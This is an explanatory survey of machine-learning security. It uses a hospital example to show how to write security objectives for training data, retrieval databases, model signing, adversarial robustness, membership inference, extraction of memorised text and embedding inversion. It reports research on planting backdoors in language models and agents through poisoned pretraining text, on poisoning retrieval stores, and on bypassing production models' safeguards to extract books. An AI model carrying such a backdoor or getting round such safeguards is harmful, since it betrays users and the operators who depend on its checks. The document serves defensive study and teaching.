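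ML practitioners have tended to fear poisoning most. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues found this in a study of 28 organisations (*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 2020), and a survey of 139 practitioners confirmed it (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022). *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft.

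All 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to work on attacks on ML. *Green Lighting ML* (Gupta and Galinkin, 2020) cites the same study as finding that 22 of the 28 did nothing to secure their ML systems. That number may have come from subtracting the six from 28. If so, it overstates the result, because a company can take some precautions without assigning anyone full-time.

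Practitioners can consider security important without knowing much about attacks on machine-learning systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* summarises a study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned, including evasion and poisoning.

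A lack of training is one explanation. Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people and found that a key obstacle was lack of exposure to attacks on ML and to the related tools, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals, whose concern about attacks on ML was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in ML.

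That result is plausible but fragile. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a pattern, was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in ML. Only the first is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and with 12 people, a single different answer could move a result across it.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their AI systems. About a third let outsiders both query the model and see its outputs, and a quarter gave no access to anything. Some 72 per cent kept their training data closed, but at least 42 per cent of those took some of the data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before the company collected it.

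The researchers also compared the answers with the assumptions behind published attacks. Fine-tuning, in the last row, means training an existing model further on one's own data.

| Assumption | Published attacks | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data | 13 of 16 poisoning papers | Under 11 per cent took that share of their data from public sources |
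| The attacker can send between 100 and 100,000 queries | 25 of 40 papers on model theft | About 12 per cent allowed that many |
| The victim fine-tunes a model from outside | 12 of 32 backdoor papers | 48 per cent did so |

The practitioners' fear of poisoning therefore looks reasonable, but the weak point is often a public website or a downloaded model rather than the company's own archive. If the hospital wrote "protect the integrity of raw data" with only its scan archive in mind, it would overlook both of these outside sources.

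Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and a quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the main questions about access. Some of those who answered may not have known exactly what outsiders could reach. Still, participants who knew more about AI security did not run less open systems, which is a reason to doubt that training alone would solve the problem.

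### Who owns each objective?

Many companies expect their suppliers to deal with security. One respondent told Kumar and colleagues that their organisation bought ML as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts likewise assumed that popular ML software libraries already resisted attacks. The company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied also rents its models, so it can do little by itself to protect the trained model, but it can still decide what it needs from the provider and check whether the provider delivers it. DSIT found that only 15 per cent of British businesses in general formally review the cyber risks from their immediate suppliers.

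The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also leaned this way. Their consensus was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One anonymous participant objected that "the model is not where the vulnerability is", and placed it in the wider system that the deploying organisation has to manage. This is a good objection, because a developer can make a model harder to fool but cannot decide which of the hospital's staff may read the scans.

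Responsibility is also unclear inside companies. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), some professionals described departments that did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially documentation, and thought another department should take it on. Participants disagreed about who was responsible for the trustworthiness of AI systems, and some were unsure who would be responsible for problems caused by purchased training data.

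Gupta and Galinkin describe a more specific gap, the hand-off from the people who build a model to those who deploy it. The builders know the model but may not think about attackers. The deployment engineers know general security practice, but they concentrate on uptime and scale and often know little about the model's weaknesses. In the hospital, a data scientist might know that the tumour model has memorised some unusual scans. If the engineer who puts it online receives only a file and an uptime target, someone is responsible for keeping the model available but no one for keeping those scans confidential. Gupta and Galinkin want defined roles and automated checks at the hand-off. Their paper is a short position paper, and they did not measure how often goals get lost this way.

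Some teams protect an objective without recognising it as one. In the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 people mentioned defences, and all 13 named conventional ones such as passwords or encryption. Eight also mentioned a measure that protects against attacks on ML, but often had built it into the pipeline without connecting it to security. This is risky because a data scientist who filters out odd training examples to improve accuracy may later remove the filter for the same reason, without considering whether it also stopped poisoned data.

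Other staff often handle bias and misuse. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before release. Two who worked for outside contractors described looking for security flaws. Others saw the job as preventing harmful content, and two tested for racial and religious bias. Asked whom they were protecting, interviewees mentioned people who easily believe false information, teenagers, and "only consumers" of their company's shopping platform.

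Commercial goals can override these efforts. One red teamer described getting a model to invent weather disasters. Managers first thought the material could promote the product on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. The study cannot show how common this is. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and excluded red teamers whose work did not concern harm to users. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience.

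Fairness work may have even less support. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which volunteers often did the fairness reviews and bias audits, managers often did not recognise the work, and it rarely helped anyone's career. In such a company, an objective to prevent bias is unlikely to last if it depends on one volunteer who may change jobs.

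## What do authenticity and integrity require of data and models?

In Xiong and colleagues' objectives, "authenticity" and "integrity" can refer to three different properties, and a team needs different evidence for each. The table below uses "hash" to mean a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file.

| Property | In the hospital | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: the data or model comes from its stated source | The scans really came from the clinic named in the record | A valid signature from the clinic |
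| Integrity of the artefact: nobody has changed the stored file | The scan in the archive is the one that arrived | A matching hash |
| Integrity of behaviour: the model works as intended under attack | The model still finds a tumour after someone has doctored the scan | Tests in which people attack the model |

Data can be authentic and unaltered and still be poisoned. Suppose the clinic clerk from the earlier example marks a certain kind of tumour as "no tumour" before the clinic signs the files. The signature is valid because the clinic did send the files, and every hash matches because nobody changed them afterwards. The hospital then trains a model on them that misses those tumours.

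Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion, poisoning and backdoors as integrity violations, so their sense of "integrity" mostly concerns how a model behaves. An engineer who takes the word to mean that a file hasn't changed could appear to meet the objective while stopping almost none of these attacks.

### Poisoning data at its source

Early research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could change datasets that people use.

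The first attack exploits the fact that many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can choose which images later users receive. Buying control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, would have cost an estimated $60.

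To see whether anyone still downloaded such lists, they bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

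The maintainer can stop this attack by publishing a hash of each original image, so that the user's software can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the datasets now come with such hashes. However, the check can discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard about 62 per cent of the surviving images, many of which had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

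The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that developers use to train language models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. The snapshot then keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attack well below that.

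Hashes do not protect against the Wikipedia attack, because the poisoned snapshot really comes from Wikipedia and has not changed since publication. Allowing more time for review does help. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back while moderators correct it. They estimated that extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 per cent.

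This work showed that an attack was feasible, but not that such attacks happen. Its search of two image datasets found no signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them.

### How much poison is enough?

Kearns's theoretical limit of about one bad example in eleven, mentioned earlier, concerns a model's overall error rate. It is a poor guide to backdoors, because they barely change that rate and can need far fewer bad examples.

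Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that larger models were safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

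The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

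These results are a good reason not to write a data objective as a percentage. Even a limit of 0.001 per cent on training text from unknown sources would allow 2.6 million such tokens in a dataset of 260 billion, about six times as many as the attack used.

The figure of 250 comes from pretraining experiments that covered only two simple behaviours, gibberish and a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text could weaken them.

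Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed the question of survival. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data for all the later training that turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it saw the trigger. One kind of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text poisoned, the most effective design gave these results:

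| Model size (parameters) | Success with ordinary text as the trigger | Success with a rare string as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are the share of prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This favours the attacker more than testing each prompt once, but it is reasonable for an agent with many users because the attacker may need to succeed only once.

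Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with much less poison, and at 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and the rate was only 0.8 per cent in a run with 20 times as much poison, so neither number is reliable. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and the effect was much weaker. The number of documents required probably depends heavily on the behaviour and on how much training follows.

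An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied the comment sections of websites as a way in. They simulated the attack on saved copies of web pages, without posting anything, and estimated the chance that a comment gets through each stage:

- 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments.
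- 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, so about 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated that, at that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work at all, because their content does not appear in the text the software extracts.

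Their results on model size seem to contradict those of Hu and colleagues. They planted a preference for one company over a competitor, and found that larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15 per cent. The results may differ because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which gives clean training more chances to correct it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until the trigger appears. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would be premature to assume that larger models are always more or always less vulnerable.

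Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × pᵃ

Here p is the poisoned fraction, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. They proved that a should be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, in which case a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so a team can't rely on an exponent measured on one model for another.

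An ordinary accuracy test can detect this general damage but is nearly useless for detecting backdoors. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, while the clean model scored 58.3 per cent.

### What should an objective for training data include?

Since neither hashes nor accuracy tests reveal data that someone poisoned at the source, a team also needs provenance, which is a record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. For the hospital, "protect the authenticity and integrity of raw data" could lead to these requirements:

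- Each training scan has a record of its clinic, scanner and date, who labelled it, and its hash on arrival.
- The training software rejects any scan whose hash has changed.
- No outside clinic supplies more than a set number of scans to a training run unless a second doctor has checked a sample of the labels.
- The hospital can remove one clinic's scans and return to a model that never learned from them.

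The third requirement uses a number instead of a percentage because of the results of Souly and colleagues. The hospital would have to find the right number by poisoning a test copy of its own model, since it can infer little about tumour scans from the figure of 250 documents for a language model.

Provenance is most useful after someone suspects a label is wrong, when the hospital needs to know which other scans came from the same clinic and which models were trained on them. It doesn't show that the label is wrong. The hospital can also use provenance to answer Microsoft's questions about tracing bad records and restoring earlier models.

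### Feature vectors and retrieval databases

An intruder can alter the numbers that reach the model without altering the scan they came from. Suppose the hospital's software measures a shadow as 14 millimetres wide and stores that width in the feature vector. An intruder then changes it to 4 before the model reads it. The original scan still matches its hash, so checking the raw data doesn't reveal the change.

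The hospital can protect the vector by having the extraction program attach a code computed from the vector and a secret key. The model's program, which has the same key, recomputes the code and rejects the vector if the two codes differ. An intruder without the key can't produce a valid code for the altered numbers. The hospital can also extract the features again from the stored scan and compare them with the vector. The comparison should allow for small rounding differences between computers to avoid false alarms.

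Neither method helps if the intruder controls the extraction program, which would then attach a valid code to false numbers. The program therefore needs the same protection as the data.

In many language-model systems, the feature vectors are embeddings in a database. The system splits documents into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives their text to the model along with the question.

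An attacker could change the text of a passage, add a new passage, or change only an embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the last attack works. In this example, each embedding is a vector of length 1, and the similarity between two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Item | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
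|---|---|---|
| The question: "What is the current dose?" | (1, 0) | |
| Current guideline | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Withdrawn guideline | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Withdrawn guideline after tampering | (1, 0) | 1 |

After the tampering, the system retrieves the withdrawn guideline instead of the current one, and the model may recommend an old dose. Someone who checked only the text of the two guidelines would find nothing wrong. An objective for such a database should therefore cover each passage together with its embedding, its source and the version of the embedding program.

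It should also restrict who can add documents. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors in agents through the agents' long-term memory or the database they retrieve text from. A person with permission to upload can do this without failing any file check, as the clerk did with the labels. The retrieved text may also contain instructions to the model, a form of prompt injection.

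### How does a signature check work?

An intruder who can write to the store of trained models can edit the parameters directly or replace the whole file, without having to poison any data. Hashes and signatures are good defences against this.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But a hash is not enough if it is on the same website as the model, because an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A signature solves this by tying the hash to a key that the intruder doesn't have.

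The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published software for signing models in April 2025 and a standard format that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher computes a hash for every file in the model, including the parameters, settings and tokenizer. It lists these hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

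CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains how the recipient checks it. For a hospital that downloads a model, the steps are:

1. Decide which publishers to trust, and confirm that the public key belongs to one of them.
2. Use the public key to check the signature on the manifest.
3. Compute the hash of every model file on the hospital's own disk.
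4. Compare each hash with the manifest, and reject the model if any of them differs.

Small numbers make the mathematics of the second step easier to follow. In RSA, one common signature method, suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the manifest's hash is 4. The publisher raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The hospital raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the manifest so that its hash was 5, the hospital would still get 4 from the signature and would reject the manifest. Anyone could work out a private key this small, but real ones are hundreds of digits long.

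Anyone who obtains a leaked private key can sign anything with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to sign models without storing a private key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues a certificate that is tied to a person's or program's login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. It records the certificate and signature in a log. A company that monitors the log can spot a model that an employee signed in its name without permission.

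*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone later uploads the model, deploys it or builds another model from it. Signing later gives an insider more time to tamper with the model before it is signed.

According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Fewer users seem to check model signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that systems that download and run models still leave signature checks to be done by hand. A signature protects users only if it is checked, so the hospital's objective should require both.

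### What does a valid signature leave unproved?

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed the manifest, and matching hashes show that the files are the ones listed. Neither shows that the model is sound. If a publisher unknowingly trains a model on data poisoned to create a backdoor and then signs the model, the signature will still be valid.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that publishers also sign statements about how they made a model or how it scored on a test. This makes it harder for publishers to deny their claims, but a signed test score can still be wrong, or come from a test that never included a backdoor's trigger. CoSAI goes too far when it claims that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a publisher's signature on a backdoored model helps to prove where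 the backdoor came from.

The signature may also leave out files that affect the model's behaviour. Language models often come with a template that wraps the user's message in extra text before it reaches the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when publishers sign the parameters but not the templates and other small files that accompany them. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack.

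Many people download a quantised version of a model instead of the file that the original developer signed. Someone else has stored the parameters with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The hashes of this smaller file can't match the original manifest. Whoever converted the model can sign the new file, but the signature proves only who made it. To verify that it is a faithful copy, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

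*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such files on the website Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion with certainty, partly because the file format has no place to record the software environment. Even so, the files are often reproducible. Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four of the collections and recreated seven of eight files exactly. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers could therefore fix much of this problem with little effort.

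Finally, Kliukovkin points out that another program with access to the same storage could alter a model after it has passed the check. Making the storage read-only for the program that runs the model reduces this risk but does not remove it. Delay is a weak reason to skip the check, because hashes can be computed while a model downloads. This added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's tests, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 per cent.

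### Evasion and adversarial risk

Evasion can defeat a model that has clean training data and intact files, because the attacker changes only the input. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made a model read stop signs as speed limit signs, and others that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which altering a single pixel changed how a model classified an image.

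Ordinary file checks can block part of this attack in the hospital. If each scanner signs its images as it takes them, any scan altered later will fail the check. The model must still be robust to anything that happens before signing, such as an object placed on the patient, and to scans from clinics whose scanners don't sign their images.

To measure how well it copes, researchers use adversarial risk. Ordinary risk is the model's expected loss, meaning its average error over the inputs it will meet in use:

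ordinary risk = E[ ℓ(h(x; θ), y) ]

As before, h(x; θ) is the model's answer for input x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the model is. E means the average over inputs. Adversarial risk lets an attacker change each input first, in the most harmful way allowed:

adversarial risk = E[ max ℓ(h(x + δ; θ), y) ], where the maximum is over all δ in Δ

Here δ is the change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, the attacker is often allowed to change each pixel by at most ε. If Δ contains only "no change", the two risks are equal.

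For a simple linear model, the worst case can be calculated exactly. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model multiplies each pixel by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which is too little for a doctor to notice. Moving one pixel in the most harmful direction shifts the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but doing this to all 10,000 pixels shifts it by 1.

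Whether a shift of 1 matters depends on the margin, which is how far the model's total falls on the correct side of the line between "tumour" and "no tumour". A negative margin means the model is wrong.

| Scan | Margin before the attack | Margin after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| E | −0.3 | −1.3 |

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the ordinary risk on these five scans is 20 per cent, since only the answer for E is wrong. The adversarial risk is 60 per cent, which an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal.

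Large neural networks are too complicated for this calculation, so testers search for harmful changes instead. They compute which direction of change in each pixel increases the loss, take a small step that way, and repeat without leaving Δ. The search may miss the worst change, so the result is only a lower limit on the adversarial risk, and a model can appear robust because the attack was weak. Some methods can prove an upper limit, but usually only for small changes or with some reduction in accuracy.

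### Setting a threshold

"Protect the integrity of the trained model" is too vague to test. The hospital could write this instead:

*On scans that contain tumours, the model must miss fewer than 5 per cent when an attacker who knows its parameters may change each pixel by up to 0.01.*

This specifies the inputs, the attacker's knowledge, the permitted changes and the limit. The numbers are illustrative. A real limit should depend on the harm a missed tumour does and how often doctors would catch the mistake.

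The test also needs enough scans. Suppose the hospital attacks the model on 2,000 tumour scans and the model misses 80, or 4 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate for this attack is probably below 4.9 per cent and the model passes. With 90 misses, the rate would be 4.5 per cent and the upper end of the range about 5.4, so the hospital could not be confident that the model met the limit. The hospital should also repeat the test with several kinds of attack and count a scan as missed if any of them succeeds.

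If the model fails, the most direct remedy is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the average loss, the algorithm looks for parameters that make the adversarial risk small:

1. Take a batch of training scans.
2. Search for the change within Δ that harms the model most on each scan.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the model does better on the changed scans, with their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

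This takes much more computing than ordinary training, because every batch includes an attack, and it can affect accuracy. The protection also depends on Δ. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone makes a large change to one pixel, because Δ did not include that change. The hospital should therefore choose Δ based on what a real attacker could do to a scan, since choosing it to make the mathematics easier may leave out the most likely attack.

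This choice is harder for text, which has no obvious equivalent of 0.01 per pixel. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A team with a language model can instead list the kinds of change it will test, such as spelling mistakes and paraphrases, and set a failure limit for each.

A good score for adversarial risk doesn't rule out a backdoor either, unless Δ includes the trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the model can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve risky commands. An objective such as "the agent never runs a program from an unapproved source without a person's consent" suits this approach, because a team can test and enforce it without knowing the trigger.

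## What must be kept confidential, and how is leakage measured?

Xiong and colleagues say the raw data, the feature vectors and the trained model should all be kept confidential. Passwords and encryption protect the stored copies, but an attacker may not need the copies. Researchers have recovered training data from trained models and text from its feature vectors, and they have copied parts of models by sending them queries. A team can measure leakage by trying these attacks on its own system. For training data, it can also prove a limit on how well some of these attacks can ever work.

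### Membership inference

Membership inference can be harmful even though it reveals only whether a record was in the training data. If the hospital trained its model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's scan was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

The attack works because training reduces a model's loss on the examples it trains on. A low loss is only weak evidence that a scan was in the training data, since some scans are easy for any model. Stronger attacks compare the loss with those of reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with the scan and some without it. Suppose the hospital's model has a loss of 0.21 on the neighbour's scan. If the reference models that saw the scan average 0.20 and those that didn't average 0.35, the scan was probably in the training data.

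The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Researchers also report the AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Because it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, it can hide an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty. A privacy objective should instead limit the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent.

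Training reference models for language models takes a lot of compute, and attacks that use less have often done no better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to find out whether those attacks were too weak. Their own attack beat guessing at every size, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training. Model size had no consistent effect on the AUC, which was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. Repetition had a clearer effect, as training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

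Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a better-controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated a late stage of its training with the official data in the official order, but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. They chose these by coin flip from 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, using one from each pair. As the reference, they used the institute's own model, which was trained on neither document in any pair.

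With this ideal reference, the AUC for documents the model had seen once was 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the basic attack identified 3.8 per cent of them. A refined score, with a separate threshold for each kind of document, raised this to 31.4 per cent. A real attacker would not have the ideal reference, but one who could retrain a model from the published recipe would do almost as well. Attacks without a reference had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for random guessing.

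Even the refined attack would produce many false positives. If an attacker tested 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag about 31 of those 100 and wrongly flag 99 others.

Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single documents. With a good reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data. A hospital that hides each patient well might therefore still reveal which clinics supplied its data. Repeated documents are also easier to detect, so removing duplicates is an easy defence. The attack caught most papers that had appeared somewhere between four and eight times.

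In the experiment, scientific papers left out of the training data also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This increase was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a paper. An auditor who looked only for increased predictability would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the excluded papers.

### Extracting memorised text

Extraction is more serious than membership inference because the attacker gets the training text itself. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it outputs the other 50 exactly.

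Models also reproduce repeated passages more often. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), two models reproduced about 1 per cent of the passages that occurred once in their training data, but 45 to 49 per cent of those that occurred at least ten times. The second group had only 26 passages, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap is very large.

Companies add safeguards against this kind of copying to their public models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025 by asking them to continue the opening of a book word for word, and then to keep going. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

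| Model | Share of the book in long, near-verbatim passages | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

This is close to a worst case. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models. But it shows that a model's refusal to repeat a text is poor evidence that the text is not in its parameters.

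A capable model can reproduce a text it has not memorised by copying it from the prompt or guessing the end of a common sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model has never seen. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24 per cent as often as endings from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were good guesses.

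They turn this comparison into a test that a hospital could use on a language model trained on doctors' reports:

1. Keep 99 similar reports out of the training data.
2. Measure how likely the model is to reproduce each of them, given its opening.
3. Take the highest of the 99 probabilities as the threshold.
4. Count a training report as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold.

If an unseen report came from the same source as the 99, all 100 would be equally likely to have the highest probability, so the test would wrongly classify it as memorised at most 1 per cent of the time. A different prompt might still extract a training report that scores below the threshold.

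For some books, the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B was as low as 10⁻²⁷. A passage just above it counts as memorised, but nobody could send enough queries to see the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues use "extractable" only for memorised text that an attacker could almost certainly obtain within a realistic number of queries. Extractability is probably the more useful measure for a model behind a public interface.

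The hospital should test for membership inference separately from extraction, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily they could detect that it was in the training data.

### Why feature vectors are not anonymous

An attacker can recover text from its embedding, at least when the text is short, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Many systems store embeddings instead of text, and their designers often assume that such recovery is impossible. The attack requires the stolen embedding and query access to the model that produced it. One model generates an initial guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings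 nearly match.

The attack recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly. On clinical notes of the same length, into which earlier researchers had inserted fake names, it recovered 89 per cent of full names. Longer passages were somewhat better protected. With an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell from 60.9 per cent at about 32 tokens to 8 per cent at about 81, although many individual words were still correct.

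Newer embedding models have not solved the problem. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used the same method on 800 texts in each category, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding program | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (older, open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |
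| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |

The health prompts were questions rather than patient records, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. But Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time. In the 2023 study, following several guesses at once raised exact recovery from 40.6 to 92 per cent, so a determined attacker could probably recover more than the table shows.

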